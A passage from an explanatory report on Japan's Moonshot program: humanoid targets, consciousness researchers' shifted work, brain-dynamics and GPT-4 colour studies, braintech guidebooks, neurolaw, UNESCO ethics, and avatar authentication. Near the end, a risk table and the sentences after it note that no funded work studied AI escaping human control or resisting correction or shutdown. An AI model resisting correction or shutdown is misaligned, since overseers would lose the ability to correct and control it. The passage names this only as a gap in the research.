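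CSTI then narrowed the goal to humanoids. In the Cabinet Office's text of the decision, it cited competition from the United States and China. It also argued that homes, tools and workplaces suit the human body, so a robot meant to work anywhere should have a similar body. CSTI dropped all three old targets for 2030, including those for a robot that at least 90 percent of people feel comfortable acting alongside and a robot that searches for scientific principles. The new target for 2030 is a prototype of a general-purpose humanoid that can finish a series of tasks at a particular site, with human support, and that private investors might fund. The targets for 2050 have not changed.

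JST opened a new call for proposals. The new director, Yasuo Kuniyoshi, reported the results in *Goal 3: Robots That Learn, Act and Live Alongside People by 2050* (Kuniyoshi, 2026). JST chose 14 of 53 applicants, and none of the 11 original managers is among them. Three large projects get 3 billion yen each over five years, and four medium ones get 1 billion each. Seven small ones get 100 million each for the first three years. Direct costs total 13.7 billion yen.

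| Manager | Size | Aim for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Tetsuya Ogata, Waseda University | Large | Change the incontinence pads of people in care |
| Kento Kawaharazuka, University of Tokyo | Large | Help people move house, do unfamiliar chores and pass skills on |
| Kensuke Harada, Osaka University | Large | Attach loads to cranes and carry out inspections |
| Sho Sakaino, University of Tsukuba | Medium | Do at least ten kinds of non-routine work, such as food production |
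| Takahiro Nozaki, Keio University | Medium | Finish jobs in food processing, construction and care despite disturbances |
| Mitsuhiro Hayashibe, Tohoku University | Medium | Do at least three farm tasks that need two arms |
| Jun Morimoto, Kyoto University | Medium | Build up new abilities from experience |

Some earlier work continues, since Ogata's robot, AIREC, comes from one of the original projects at the same university. In a small project that would bring Goal 3 closer to Goal 1's work, Natsue Yoshimura of the Institute of Science Tokyo wants to use biological signals from people and monkeys to teach robots how much physical help feels comfortable.

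### Does better AI make the operator unnecessary?

CSTI expects avatars and AI robots to complement each other. It points out that avatars are already spreading in reception and customer service, and that Japan needs both avatars and robots because of its labour shortage. But it does not say which jobs will still need an operator once the robots improve.

The plans for Goal 3 give some support to CSTI's view. Goal 3's humanoids may still need human help in 2030, and Kuniyoshi suggests that operators could control them through Goal 1's avatar platform. Operators also produce training data. Kuniyoshi says Chinese companies have people control robots remotely so that the robots can learn from the recordings, and Araya trained its arm in the same way. This creates work for operators now but is meant to make robots need them less. Kuniyoshi would also like extra funding for robots that can keep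 working when the connection fails, which would remove another reason to keep an operator connected.

Under the fan-out formula, fewer operators are likely to be needed per avatar as robots improve. If each avatar needs help 10 percent of the time, 1,000 avatars need at least 100 operators, but at 1 percent the minimum falls to ten. The number of operators could still grow if avatars spread fast enough, but each avatar would provide a tenth as much work for operators. When an avatar is only meant to fill a vacancy, as in Hagita's clean-room example, an employer would have little reason to keep the operator once a robot could do the job alone.

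The café is different because its purpose is to give disabled people work and company. The pilots said entertaining customers was one of their favourite parts of the job, and customers enjoyed recognising the same person in two robots. A robot that served coffee by itself would solve a staffing problem but take away the pilots' jobs. Better AI could still help the pilots, for example by steering the serving robot while they talk.

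A paralysed person who controls a robot arm is both its operator and the person it serves. The arm can learn to lift a mug without help, but it still has to detect whether the user wants a drink.

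## What became of consciousness science inside the project?

By fiscal 2024, Kanai's project was paying a group to study whether people feel that they are the ones acting when, for example, they lift a mug with a robot arm. Such work on subjective experience was unusual in the project. Five of its task leaders had worked on consciousness or closely related questions before 2020, but most of them now decoded speech, estimated moods or organised other people's research. The main consciousness research that continued within the project was Masafumi Oizumi's theoretical work, which compares awake and anaesthetised brains. Other grants paid for much of the research on experience itself.

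### Five careers before Moonshot

Kanai first studied why perception can change when the picture does not. In 2010, at University College London, he, Bahador Bahrami and Geraint Rees linked the structure of people's parietal cortex, a region toward the back of the brain, to how often their view of an ambiguous figure flips. He founded Araya in 2013.

An earlier grant gives a good idea of what he wanted to do there. JST's *Construction of artificial consciousness and its application in real life situations* describes a CREST project he led, in which he planned to use principles from theories of the brain and consciousness to build artificial systems with "conscious experience, intention and will". This fits a researcher who hoped to understand consciousness by building it, though it doesn't state why he started the company. He had also brought consciousness research and AI together before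 Moonshot existed.

Oizumi worked on integrated information theory, according to which a system is conscious to the degree that the whole contains information its separate parts do not. In 2014 he set out the third version of the theory with Larissa Albantakis and its creator, Giulio Tononi. He later worked at Araya, where he and Kanai helped develop faster ways to do the theory's calculations, and then moved to the University of Tokyo.

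Shuntaro Sasai came from Tononi's group in Wisconsin. In a 2016 experiment there, people in a brain scanner drove a simulated car while listening either to directions or to an unrelated radio show. The brain networks for driving and listening shared information when people heard the directions, but not when they heard the radio show. Sasai and his colleagues suggested from this that one brain can temporarily work as two separate streams.

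Ai Koizumi and Katsumi Watanabe studied what people feel or do without knowing why. In a 2016 study at ATR, Koizumi and her colleagues taught volunteers to fear two coloured patterns, then rewarded them whenever their brain activity resembled the response to one of the patterns. The volunteers did not know what the reward was for, yet their fear of that pattern fell. In the same year, a team including Watanabe secretly altered people's voices as they read aloud. Most people did not notice, but their mood tended to shift toward the emotion in the altered voice.

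The table shows what Moonshot paid the five to do, according to Kanai's report for fiscal 2024.

| Researcher | Official subject of the task | Main work in fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ryota Kanai, Araya | Issues common to the project, and putting results to use | Surveys, guidance for companies, public outreach |
| Shuntaro Sasai, Araya | Mathematics for sharing and integrating brain information | Decoding speech from EEG |
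| Masafumi Oizumi, University of Tokyo | The cost of changing brain states, and how to control them | Theory of brain activity, tested on recordings |
| Katsumi Watanabe, Waseda University | Estimating mental and physical state without contact | Feelings of control and ownership with several operators |
| Ai Koizumi, Sony CSL | Estimating mood without contact | Experiments on groups, breathing and emotion |

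Sasai moved furthest from his earlier subject, although the title of his task still refers to integrating information.

Koizumi stayed closer to her earlier work, although the aim changed from altering fear to detecting it. Her group designed a task to get about three people at a time to interact naturally, and started developing software to track their movements and the distances between them on video. It eventually aims to predict anxiety, depression and signs of post-traumatic stress. The group also recorded EEG from 40 people to study how breathing could be used to estimate and control emotion, but had not yet published the results.

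Watanabe's work, by contrast, moved toward questions about experience. After a major change of plan in fiscal 2023, his task shifted from estimating people's states to studying their sense of control over avatars.

### The cost of keeping a brain in one state

Oizumi's main result concerns how strongly brain activity, treated as a physical process, runs in one direction. When people walk steadily clockwise around a circular track, the number of people at each point stays the same, but a film of them played backwards would show them walking anticlockwise. Physicists measure this difference between forward and backward as the *entropy production rate*, which in a simple physical system corresponds to energy lost as heat.

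Sekizawa, Ito and Oizumi (2023), in *Decomposing Thermodynamic Dissipation of Linear Langevin Systems via Oscillatory Modes*, worked out how brain rhythms contribute to this rate. They started from a known division of the rate into two parts. The excess part comes from changes in the overall pattern, as when the crowd leaves the track. The housekeeping part comes from circulation that doesn't change the overall pattern, like the people walking around the track.

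Circulation of this kind can be broken down into separate oscillations. Sekizawa and his co-authors proved that each makes its own contribution, which is never negative, and that the contributions add up to the whole:

housekeeping rate = Σₖ (2π*f*ₖ)² *J*ₖ

Here *f*ₖ is the frequency of oscillation *k*, and *J*ₖ is its strength relative to the random noise at each electrode, summed over all electrodes. Stronger and faster oscillations contribute more. Because the frequency is squared, a rhythm of 6 cycles a second contributes nine times as much as an equally strong rhythm of 2 cycles a second.

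The formula assumes that the activity follows a linear model, in which activity at each moment is a fixed weighted sum of the activity just before it, plus noise. Brains are not linear, but Sekizawa and colleagues cite earlier work in which linear models predicted ECoG recordings better than nonlinear ones.

### Awake and anaesthetised monkeys

They applied the formula to a public set of ECoG recordings from four monkeys. The animals were awake with their eyes open, awake with their eyes closed, or under one of four anaesthetic treatments. The researchers divided the recordings into 60-second stretches and fitted the model to each.

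In the awake monkeys, slow delta waves (0.5 to 4 cycles a second) made up about half of the total, and faster theta and alpha waves (4 to 13 cycles a second) made up the rest. Under most anaesthetics, delta waves made up nearly all of it.

Researchers already knew that anaesthesia strengthens delta waves, but that alone did not guarantee the result. The formula puts slow waves at a large disadvantage, so they had to become much stronger to dominate.

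The exception was ketamine used alone, which gave no consistent pattern. People under ketamine can be unresponsive and still have vivid, dreamlike experiences, so a measure that tracks consciousness should behave differently with this drug. But only two monkeys received ketamine alone, too few to tell whether the drug is really different.

The total rate would be a poor measure of consciousness. It was higher under two of the treatments than in the awake state. Under propofol it was lower than when the monkeys were awake with their eyes closed, and under ketamine the results were inconsistent. An earlier analysis of the same recordings found that the rate fell under every anaesthetic. That analysis reduced the activity to a few simplified states, whereas Sekizawa and colleagues kept all the electrodes but used a linear model. The balance between slow and fast waves is the more reliable finding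 until someone explains why the two analyses disagree about the rate.

The researchers filtered slow drifts out of the data with a cutoff set at 2 cycles a second, which falls inside the delta band. The delta figures may therefore mainly reflect the faster half of the band and could understate the slowest waves' contribution.

ECoG picks up the combined activity of many neurons. The paper states that the "cost" is a rate describing how irreversible this signal is, which need not match the heat the brain gives off. The rate therefore doesn't measure the energy the brain uses, but it still sets mathematical limits on how quickly and precisely the recorded activity can change.

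Oizumi's task was to find the cost of moving the brain from one state to another, but the experiment measured the cost of staying in a state. The analysis assumes that the brain stays in a steady state during each 60-second stretch, which makes the excess part of the cost zero. Kanai's report nevertheless describes the result as a transition cost. An engineer who wants to push a brain from drowsy to alert would also need to know the excess part.

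The steady-state measure is useful in itself for consciousness science. Sekizawa and colleagues suggest that it could help doctors assess patients who may be conscious but cannot respond, though they did not test it on any such patients. Misako Komatsu's group in the project also worked on distinguishing wakefulness from anaesthesia. With Japan's National Center of Neurology and Psychiatry, it built a computer model of the macaque brain that estimates from ECoG which state an animal is in.

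Oizumi's group has since been extending the method to nonlinear activity. According to Kanai's report, the extension works on a standard model of a single neuron, but the report does not describe a test on brain recordings.

### How easily can a pulse steer the brain?

In a 2025 preprint that Kanai's report summarises, Shikauchi and colleagues in Oizumi's group asked how far, and in which directions, stimulation can shift brain activity. Engineers use a table of numbers called the *controllability Gramian* to answer the same question about machines. Calculating it normally requires a model of how the system behaves on its own and how it responds to each input.

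The group showed that a short magnetic pulse makes the model unnecessary. In the simplest case, with one stimulation site, if **y**ₜ is the list of electrode readings *t* steps after the pulse, the table is

*W* = Σₜ **y**ₜ**y**ₜᵀ

Suppose two electrodes read (3, 1), then (2, 0), then (1, −1) after a pulse. Summing the squares of the readings gives 14 for the first electrode and 2 for the second, and summing the products of the paired readings gives 2. These sums form the matrix *W*, with 14 and 2 on the diagonal and 2 in the other two entries. The least effort needed to produce a pattern **x** is **x**ᵀ*W*⁻¹**x**, which is 1/12 for changing only the first electrode's reading by one unit and 7/12 for changing only the second's. The pulse can therefore steer activity at the first electrode with a seventh of the effort needed at the second.

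The group tried the method on EEG from volunteers who received magnetic pulses while resting, moving or imagining a movement. The Gramian distinguished rest from the movement tasks, but not real from imagined movement. The report gives no accuracy for either comparison.

The failure to distinguish real from imagined movement could be good news for brain-machine interfaces. If the brain responds to stimulation the same way in both cases, settings that researchers find while people move might also work for people who can only imagine moving. But there may be a difference that this method could not detect, or that would only show up with more volunteers.

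Consciousness researchers also combine magnetic pulses with EEG, using the complexity of the brain's response to judge whether an unresponsive patient may be conscious. Oizumi's group used the same kind of experiment to study how to control the brain, which is closer to engineering. In a related preprint, the group worked out which frequency of stimulation would reveal most about activity that normally dies away too quickly to observe. The group had tested this only in simulations.

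### Who feels in control of a shared avatar?

Watanabe's group studied the *sense of agency*, which is the feeling that you are causing an action, and *body ownership*, which is the feeling that a body or body part is yours. People rarely notice either feeling until something disturbs it. A person can have one without the other. For example, if someone else lifts your arm, you still feel that the arm is yours, but you don't feel that you are causing the movement.

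The group started a joint study with Minamizawa's project on agency in avatars with several operators, to learn whether each person steering a shared robot feels in control or nobody does. The study began with a computer cursor. Several people move their own mice, and the computer combines the mouse positions into one cursor, giving some people more influence than others.

Suppose three people have 70, 20 and 10 percent of the control of a cursor. If all three move their mice 10 centimetres to the right, the cursor does the same. The person with 10 percent sees exactly the movement they intended and may feel fully in control, despite contributing only one centimetre of it. If that person moves 10 centimetres to the left instead, the cursor still goes 8 centimetres to the right, and the feeling will probably vanish. By varying the shares and the amount of agreement, researchers could find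 out whether the feeling depends on a person's actual influence or only on getting the result they wanted.

Measuring the feeling is harder than setting up the cursor. Researchers can ask people, but the answers may reflect what people think they should feel. The group's survey of earlier research found only a few objective measures:

- **Temporal binding.** People tend to judge the gap between an action and its result as shorter when they feel that they caused the result.
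- **Sensory attenuation.** A touch or sound usually seems weaker when people produce it themselves.
- **Skin response.** Changes in the skin's electrical properties can show how strongly someone reacts to what happens to a body.

Recent studies suggest that temporal binding, one of the few available measures of agency, may not track it at all. A study of shared avatars that relied on temporal binding could therefore produce precise measurements of something other than agency.

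At the end of fiscal 2024 the group had a nearly complete test system but no results with several operators, and expected to catch up with its milestone in the first half of fiscal 2025. It had published two smaller findings. People who feel more agency over something also tend to feel more ownership of it, and cultures differ in whether people treat an AI system as a partner or an opponent when making decisions with it.

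Interest in the subject extended beyond Watanabe's group. Goal 1, Internet of Brains and Araya were the main sponsors of a 2025 workshop on agency and trust in robotic avatars. On the workshop's *Sponsors & Support* page, the organisers gave a practical reason for the support, which was to understand what people need to work well with avatars. By late 2026 Watanabe was no longer on JST's list of task leaders, so it is unclear who would continue the study inside the project.

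### Does GPT-4 arrange colours as people do?

The work closest to the classic problem of subjective experience compared how people experience colours. Nobody can check directly whether your red looks like mine, but researchers can ask each of us how similar red is to orange, orange to brown and so on, then compare our answers. If the two patterns of similarity match in enough detail, it becomes harder to argue that our experiences are completely different.

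Kawakita and colleagues used this approach to compare people with OpenAI's language models. They used ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness, who judged how different two colours looked. The pairs came from a set of 93 colours. They then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same pairs. In the main experiment, the models received each colour as a hex code, the six-character label that web designers use, and did not see the colour itself.

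The simplest comparison is to line up the same pairs and see whether the ratings rise and fall together. This can hide differences in detail, since a model could know that reds differ from blues without being able to tell one red from another. The researchers therefore removed the labels and had a computer match the two sets of colours using only the distances within each set, much as the project's researchers matched concepts between brains. Their method, Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, looks for the matching Γ that minimises

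Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

*D*ᵢⱼ is the difference between colours *i* and *j* for people, and *D*′ₖₗ is the difference between colours *k* and *l* for the model. Γᵢₖ is how strongly the computer matches colour *i* in the first set with colour *k* in the second. The total is small when colours that are far apart in one set match colours equally far apart in the other. The researchers ran the search 500 times and kept the best matching.

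Each row compares one source with people who have typical colour vision.

| Compared with | Correlation of ratings | Colours matched correctly, out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | **0.77** | **85** |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 |
| LAB, a standard formula for colour difference | 0.71 | 4 |
| RGB, the mix of red, green and blue light | 0.60 | 5 |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7 |
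| Random matching | – | 1 |

GPT-4 matched people far better than you would expect from its correlation with their ratings. LAB correlated with human ratings almost as well but matched only four colours correctly, so GPT-4 was not simply applying one of these standard formulas to the colour codes. A version that was shown coloured patches gave similar results, with slightly fewer correct matches.

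This does not show that GPT-4 experiences colour. It may have learned from its training text how people describe and compare colours. Most of that text was probably also in the participants' language, which could have helped. The researchers leave open whether GPT-4's internal representations resemble human ones, because they had only its answers.

The result is a problem for anyone who wants to infer experience from similarity ratings alone. If a matching pattern of ratings were enough to show a matching experience, GPT-4 would see colours much as most people do, even with no visual input, while colour-blind people would not. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to accept that the ratings leave something out. The ratings could still be useful for comparing people, since we already have good reason to think that other people have experiences.

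According to the paper's acknowledgements, Moonshot grant JPMJMS2012 supported Kawakita and Oizumi. Oizumi also had a Japanese grant from outside Moonshot. The two had the idea for the study, and Kawakita collected the AI models' answers. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and Naotsugu Tsuchiya designed and ran the experiments on human perception, with support from Australian, Japanese and private funders.

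### Sixteen papers by subject

Individual studies can give a misleading picture of a project this large, so the table includes all 16 papers and preprints for which Kanai's fiscal 2024 report gives an author and place of publication. It leaves out posters and unfinished papers. Each paper or preprint appears once, under its main question.

| Main subject | Papers | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
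| Decoding or translating brain signals | 4 | Fast EEG calibration, translation between brains, picture search, generated images and text |
| Devices, training and AI tools | 4 | Piano exoskeleton, pressure sensors in shoes, virtual golf training, AI that follows a person's gaze |
| Theory of brain activity | 4 | All from Oizumi's group |
| Other brain research | 4 | Emotions, word meanings in schizophrenia, wiring of macaque and human brains, synchrony on video calls |
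| Consciousness | 0 | – |
| Ethics and law | 0 | – |
| AI safety | 0 | – |

The count of zero for consciousness depends on a judgement. The paper on awake and anaesthetised monkeys is classed here as theory because its main question is how oscillations contribute to entropy production. It could reasonably be counted as consciousness science, and perhaps the study of emotions could too, but that would still make only two of the 16.

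The report gives a total of 48 papers for the year, so the sample covers at most a third of them, and the group leaders chose which to mention. It leaves out the colour study, which also came out in 2024 and would be the clearest consciousness paper, and Watanabe's two papers, which the report describes but does not cite. The zero for ethics and law is misleading, because that year the project published two legal papers and a long report on the law of brain technology. These also lack full citations.

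The table is therefore better evidence of what the project chose to emphasise in one year than of everything it paid for. The counts also don't show how much money each subject received, and four theory papers may have cost far less than one implant study.

### Where the consciousness questions went

Within the project, Oizumi continued to study how conscious and unconscious brains differ. Moonshot was only one of the funders of this work. The monkey paper acknowledges the same Moonshot grant for his part, along with a CREST grant and grants from Japan's main public scheme for academic research. His co-authors had other funding.

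Researchers pursued other questions in a more practical form. Sasai, who had been interested in how a brain integrates information, turned to decoding words from brain activity. Koizumi, who had worked on emotion outside awareness, turned to looking for signs of poor mental health. Watanabe's group still studied agency, but chose a problem that mattered to avatars. Kanai's control over budgets gave him a direct influence on such choices. But researchers also change subjects for their own reasons, and it is possible that none of the five was pressured to do so.

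Sponsors other than Moonshot funded the most direct research on experience. CREST funded Kanai's attempt to build artificial consciousness. Tsuchiya leads Qualia Structure, a Japanese research program that studies how experiences such as colours relate to one another, and Oizumi has a grant from it. Moonshot therefore does not seem to have taken over Japanese consciousness science, since some of the same people could get public money for both Moonshot work and consciousness research.

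Kanai presented Moonshot as engineering at the Japan Neuroscience Society's annual meeting. *Moonshot's ambitious goal* (Kanai, 2023) has the keywords brain-machine interfaces, neurotechnology, AI and Moonshot. JST sponsored the session, so this focus is not surprising. But his company, Araya, had not dropped consciousness research. By early December 2025, Kanai had reposted a call for about 20 postdoctoral researchers there, which listed computational models of consciousness directly after scaling laws for brain decoding (Kanai, 2025).

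## Which risks did the program pay people to study?

Goal 1 paid researchers to study whether consumer brain devices are safe and effective, how the law should treat brain data, how to prove who is operating an avatar, and how to keep the avatar's connection stable. Most of this work concerns harm to one user, customer or worker at a time. The published reports on Goal 1 describe no research on AI systems escaping human control.

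### Do consumer brain devices work?

Consumers can buy headbands marketed as improving sleep or concentration. Kanai's project aimed to give buyers and makers of such products reliable information, and published its first *Braintech Guidebook*, for consumers, in 2022. According to Keio University (2022), the book covers the devices' risks and ethical problems and explains how they differ from medical devices. It leaves out products for medicine and research. Outside the program, the health ministry published evaluation criteria for medical brain-computer interfaces in March 2026.

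Four of the five people on the guidebook committee led research tasks in Kanai's project. They know the technology well, but they also benefit if the public trusts it. The committee published a conflict-of-interest statement, invited comments on a draft, and published its replies.

The *Evidence Book* followed in July 2023. ATR, Araya and Keio University said at the time that a team of researchers and students had checked claims that sellers often make. The team used systematic reviews, which means searching for all the studies on a question by a fixed method, judging their quality and weighing the results together. Kanai's report for fiscal 2024 lists 12 questions covering three techniques.

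| Technique | Questions | Reviews finished by March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurofeedback | Does it improve movement, memory, sleep or concentration? | All four |
| Brain stimulation from outside the head | Does it improve movement, memory, sleep or concentration? | All four |
| EEG | Can it measure relaxation, stress, concentration or emotion? | Relaxation and emotion |

In neurofeedback, people see or hear a live measure of their own brain activity and try to change it. Six members of the Evidence Book team published a review of its effect on attention, *Efficacy of neurofeedback training for improving attentional performance in healthy adults* (Kimura, Noyama and colleagues, 2024). The review covers 41 randomised trials and combines the results of 15, with 569 participants. Training improved attention by 0.27 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person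 would do better than about 61 percent of the comparison group, instead of 50 percent.

But some comparison groups did nothing, while others had sham training, which looks the same but does not train the intended brain activity. In the eight trials with sham training, Kimura and colleagues found no significant benefit. The improvement may therefore come from practice or from expecting to improve, although eight trials could also miss a small real effect. A company could cite the overall result to sell a headband without mentioning that the brain signal may not be responsible for the advantage.

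There is less evidence about the training's safety, because at least 21 of the 41 trials did not report whether anyone had a headache, nausea, dizziness or another ill effect.

The 2025 preprint *Does wearable neurofeedback training improve memory aptitudes in healthy adults?* addresses another of the 12 questions. It combines 24 trials and finds a similar benefit of 0.28 standard deviations, with better results from daily sessions of more than 30 minutes. As with attention, only a comparison with sham training can show how much of the benefit comes from the feedback itself.

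### Why the authors avoided the word "checklist"

The second guidebook, from July 2024, is for companies. It has a table of things to consider under four headings:

- **Law:** whether the product counts as a medical device, and how the company handles personal data.
- **Safety:** the physical product, its effects on the body, and information security.
- **Scientific validity:** whether the product works or measures accurately, and how the company tested it.
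- **Information for consumers:** how to use the product and what to expect from it.

Five imaginary products show how these points apply. The table works as a checklist, but the authors deliberately did not call it one. According to Kanai's report, they worried that companies would advertise a product that passed a publicly funded "checklist" as government-approved. JST's English progress report nevertheless describes the guidebook as containing "a practical checklist".

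The announcement of Keio University's *Braintech Guidebook Vol. 2* (2024) stresses that the book is not a standard and does not certify anything. In the same announcement, Kanai's team argued that rules out of proportion to a product's risk could raise costs and keep useful, low-risk devices from consumers. That concern is reasonable, but a company can ignore the guidebook and follow only existing law. The team had found that the rules for consumer brain devices were the same as those for ordinary appliances and health gadgets.

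The project also presents the guidebooks as a contribution to international rules because the OECD included them in its *Neurotechnology Toolkit* (2024), a guide for policymakers. This is a smaller achievement than it sounds, because the books appear in a list of publications and other resources at the back, according to Keio University. The progress report says the second guidebook was included, but the toolkit is dated April 2024, three months before that guidebook came out. Unless the OECD later updated the list, the list must refer to the earlier books.

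### Brain data and the law

A brain recording may contain more information than the person realised when they agreed to it, and a better decoder may extract that information years later. An EEG recorded during a game, for example, might one day reveal an illness. Such risks are part of *neurolaw*, the law on brain technology. People's control over information about their own minds is usually called *mental privacy*.

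In fiscal 2024 Keigo Komamura's law group published its long report on neurolaw, ran a session at the International Neuroethics Society's meeting in Baltimore, and held a workshop with Marcello Ienca, an ethicist known for proposing new human rights for the brain. The UN Human Rights Council asked Komamura to comment on a report it was preparing. Kanai's report mostly lists the group's events and publications, so it does not make clear which laws the group wants to change.

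The project also has rules for its own volunteers' data. Researchers replace names with codes, a separate auditor checks the system, and volunteers can ask for their data to be deleted, including data already collected. When the project ends, the researchers are to destroy the list that links codes to names. This protects volunteers' identities, but anyone who asks for deletion afterward may be too late, because nobody will know which recording is theirs.

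### The UNESCO recommendation

In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted the first global standard on the ethics of neurotechnology. UN News (2025) describes the recommendation as non-binding guidance on which countries can base national policy. UNESCO's announcement dates the adoption to 5 November, while a brochure by UNESCO's Canadian, German and British national commissions gives 11 November. Smedley (2025), writing for the British commission, says it took effect on 12 November.

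The table draws on the brochure's summary of the adopted text.

| Area | What states should do |
|---|---|
| Data | Require explicit consent or another legal basis before anyone collects or shares brain data, except in life-threatening emergencies |
| Work | Keep any use voluntary, give workers a say in the decision, and stop employers from using the data outside working hours or for purposes workers have not agreed to |
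| Children | Allow treatment and other well-proven uses in the child's interest, but not performance enhancement for healthy children |
| Consumer products | Make it easy to opt out of brain sensors in products such as smart glasses and earbuds, and address marketing during sleep and dreams |
| Enhancement | Make sure that policies on it do not increase inequality or discrimination |
| Medicine | Support research and give people access regardless of income or location |

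The recommendation also covers data from outside the brain, such as eye movements, heart rate and skin conductance, if someone could use it to infer a mental state. This matters for Goal 1 because a company could not avoid the rules by replacing an EEG cap with a camera. The rules would probably cover Ai Koizumi's plan to detect anxiety and depression from video, and Kanai's plan to compare the concentration of experienced and new managers on building sites. If an employer used such a system, the managers should be free to refuse it.

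### How much of the recommendation is Kanai's?

Kanai wrote in his report for fiscal 2024 that he helped draft the recommendation as a member of the expert group. Keio University reported that UNESCO chose him as one of 24 experts because of his work on the guidebooks.

JST's March 2026 review went further, calling the text a recommendation that Kanai had produced as vice-chair. UNESCO's announcement, carried by both Infomediu's *Ethics of neurotechnology* and AZERTAC, lists the French scientist Hervé Chneiweiss and the American professor Nita Farahany as the chairs. A group with two chairs can also have a vice-chair, so the accounts do not conflict, but of these sources only JST's review gives Kanai that title.

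JST's wording also gives Kanai too much credit for the result. The experts drew on more than 8,000 contributions from governments, companies, academics and civil society. According to the brochure, UNESCO's 194 member states then negotiated the text word by word. Mitsuaki Takemi's group, which produced the guidebooks, believes the text partly reflects its work, but Kanai's report identifies no passage that came from the group.

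### Who is operating the avatar?

A customer talking to an avatar usually cannot see the person behind it. Someone who stole an operator's password could use the avatar to deceive customers or to move a robot in someone's home. A login check would also miss a person who took over after the real operator walked away.

Fumio Shimpo's project therefore works on *continuous authentication*, in which a computer checks the operator's identity throughout a session. The team collected 11 kinds of authentication data from 1,099 people, which JST calls the largest such collection in the world. Researchers can compare about 600,000 pairs of these people to see how often the system mistakes one person for another.

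If the system checked the operator's identity once a minute and wrongly rejected them 1 percent of the time, it would interrupt an eight-hour shift about five times. Combining several checks could reduce the errors, although the evaluators doubted that the team's combination was practical. A system that relied on voice and expression could also lock out operators who cannot speak or move their faces, who are among the disabled people avatars are meant to help. And to prevent impersonation, the system would have to monitor workers' bodies all day, which creates a new privacy problem.

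Comparing 600,000 pairs of ordinary people does not show how the system would cope with a criminal who uses AI to copy an operator's face or voice. The evaluators asked the project to prepare in its second half for a range of attacks.

People can bully avatars as well as use them to impersonate others. Ishiguro's project has compared this bullying in Japan and Spain, though JST does not report the results.

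### What a certified avatar would mean

Shimpo's team has also proposed a scheme for certifying avatars, which it had not planned to complete until 2030. The proposal has five parts: a definition of the avatars it covers, what is assessed, what the assessment consists of, which management standards apply, and a certification mark. JST compares the mark to the one Japan requires on electrical goods.

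The management standard is JIS Q 42001, the Japanese version of an international standard for organisations that develop or use AI. Japan published it in August 2025, and JST credits Shimpo and members of his team with leading the work. Under a standard of this kind, an organisation has to identify the risks of its AI systems, decide who is responsible for them, and keep checking that its precautions work.

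An auditor can confirm that a company follows such a process without testing whether a particular avatar is safe. The certification scheme would therefore also need technical tests of the avatars, but JST's summary does not describe any.

Two other signs of progress should be read with similar care. ISMS-AC, a Japanese accreditation body, has started work under the scheme, but it approves the organisations that issue certificates and does not inspect avatars. Ishiguro's avatars at the Osaka exposition carried the new mark, which uses anti-counterfeiting technology from banknotes and passports. This showed that the mark is hard to forge, but JST does not report which tests the avatars passed to earn it.

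The project has done a good deal of other legal and ethical work, including 30 public events on ethics and several books on avatars and the law. Fumihito Arai's project has studied which safety standards devices inside the body would have to meet and how to handle the sensitive medical data they collect.

### When the connection fails

An operator can get used to a steady delay. If every command takes a fifth of a second to arrive, the operator learns to move a little early. Adjusting is much harder when one command takes a twentieth of a second and the next takes a third, because the robot speeds up and slows down unpredictably. Engineers call this variation in delay *jitter*. A common remedy is to hold back the commands that arrive early so that all of them take equally long, but this increases the average delay.

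Takeshi Matsumura's project works on this and related problems. Its system monitors connection quality, reduces jitter, and switches to a better route when needed. When many devices share a wireless network, it can give more capacity to the most urgent signals. The team tested parts of the system on a two-armed robot and measured delays between Japan and other countries to learn what overseas operators would face. It has also proposed avatars as a use for future 6G mobile networks.

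JST reports that these methods made remote control more stable, but does not say by how much. The methods are meant to keep the connection working, and they do not determine what a robot should do if it loses the connection while lifting a patient. Stopping at once may be dangerous in that case, though it may be safe for a reception robot.

### Science fiction as public consultation

The guidebooks cover devices that people can already buy. Kanai's project publishes manga and short fiction under the name *Neu World* to find out what the public thinks about devices that do not exist yet. Readers can react more easily to a character who shares a memory through an implant than to a description of electrodes. The site had about 120,000 visits in a year, and the team has held exhibitions, readings and discussions in Japan and San Francisco.

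*Neu World* has two weaknesses as public consultation. People who seek out science fiction about brain technology are unlikely to be typical of the public. The work also has mixed purposes, since JST's review describes it as a way both to collect feedback and to promote the future that the project wants to create.

Kanai's report argues that the stories make people think. The team analysed social media posts about them and found that many contained questions about the future and society. But the report does not mention any research plan that changed because of what readers wrote. Two smaller or narrower consultations did have visible effects, though. The guidebook committee used public comments to revise its text, and Ushiba's group redesigned its EEG headphones after students and disabled people had tried them in a race.

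### Risks and funded work

The table shows how far the work in the published Goal 1 reports covered each of seven risks. "Studied" means that the risk was clearly part of at least one group's task, and "touched on" means that the work was relevant but mainly about something else.

| Risk | Funded work | Status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from brain devices | Guidebooks and Evidence Book | **Studied** | Side effects, which many trials do not report |
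| Loss of privacy | Komamura's law group, UNESCO drafting | **Studied** | Specific changes to the law |
| Impersonation | Shimpo's authentication work | **Studied** | Deliberate attacks |
| Network failure | Matsumura's project | **Studied** | Design for many operators and avatars |
| Loss of agency | Watanabe's work on shared avatars, Araya's tests of automation | **Studied** | Whether AI-expanded sentences match what a patient means |
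| Misuse of capable AI | Authentication, AI management standard | **Touched on** | Large-scale misuse, such as cyberattacks by AI agents |
| AI escaping human control | None reported | **Absent** | Whether AI systems resist correction or shutdown |

The entry for misuse is a matter of judgement, because authentication and JIS Q 42001 are both relevant to misuse, but neither is a study of what a highly capable AI system could help someone do. Authentication would make it harder to use a stolen avatar for fraud, and a company following JIS Q 42001 might decide to examine how criminals could use its AI.

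A topic's absence from these reports is also weaker evidence than a stated exclusion would be. Researchers write the reports to show a funder that they have met their milestones, so they could easily leave out a small side study or a discussion that led nowhere. An instruction from JST not to propose work on losing control of AI would show that someone had considered the subject and rejected it. The Goal 1 documents contain no such instruction, and MEXT's original concept even listed the safety of AI among the matters needing attention. Researchers may simply not have proposed any such work.

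## Did the funding turn consciousness researchers away from catastrophic-risk research?

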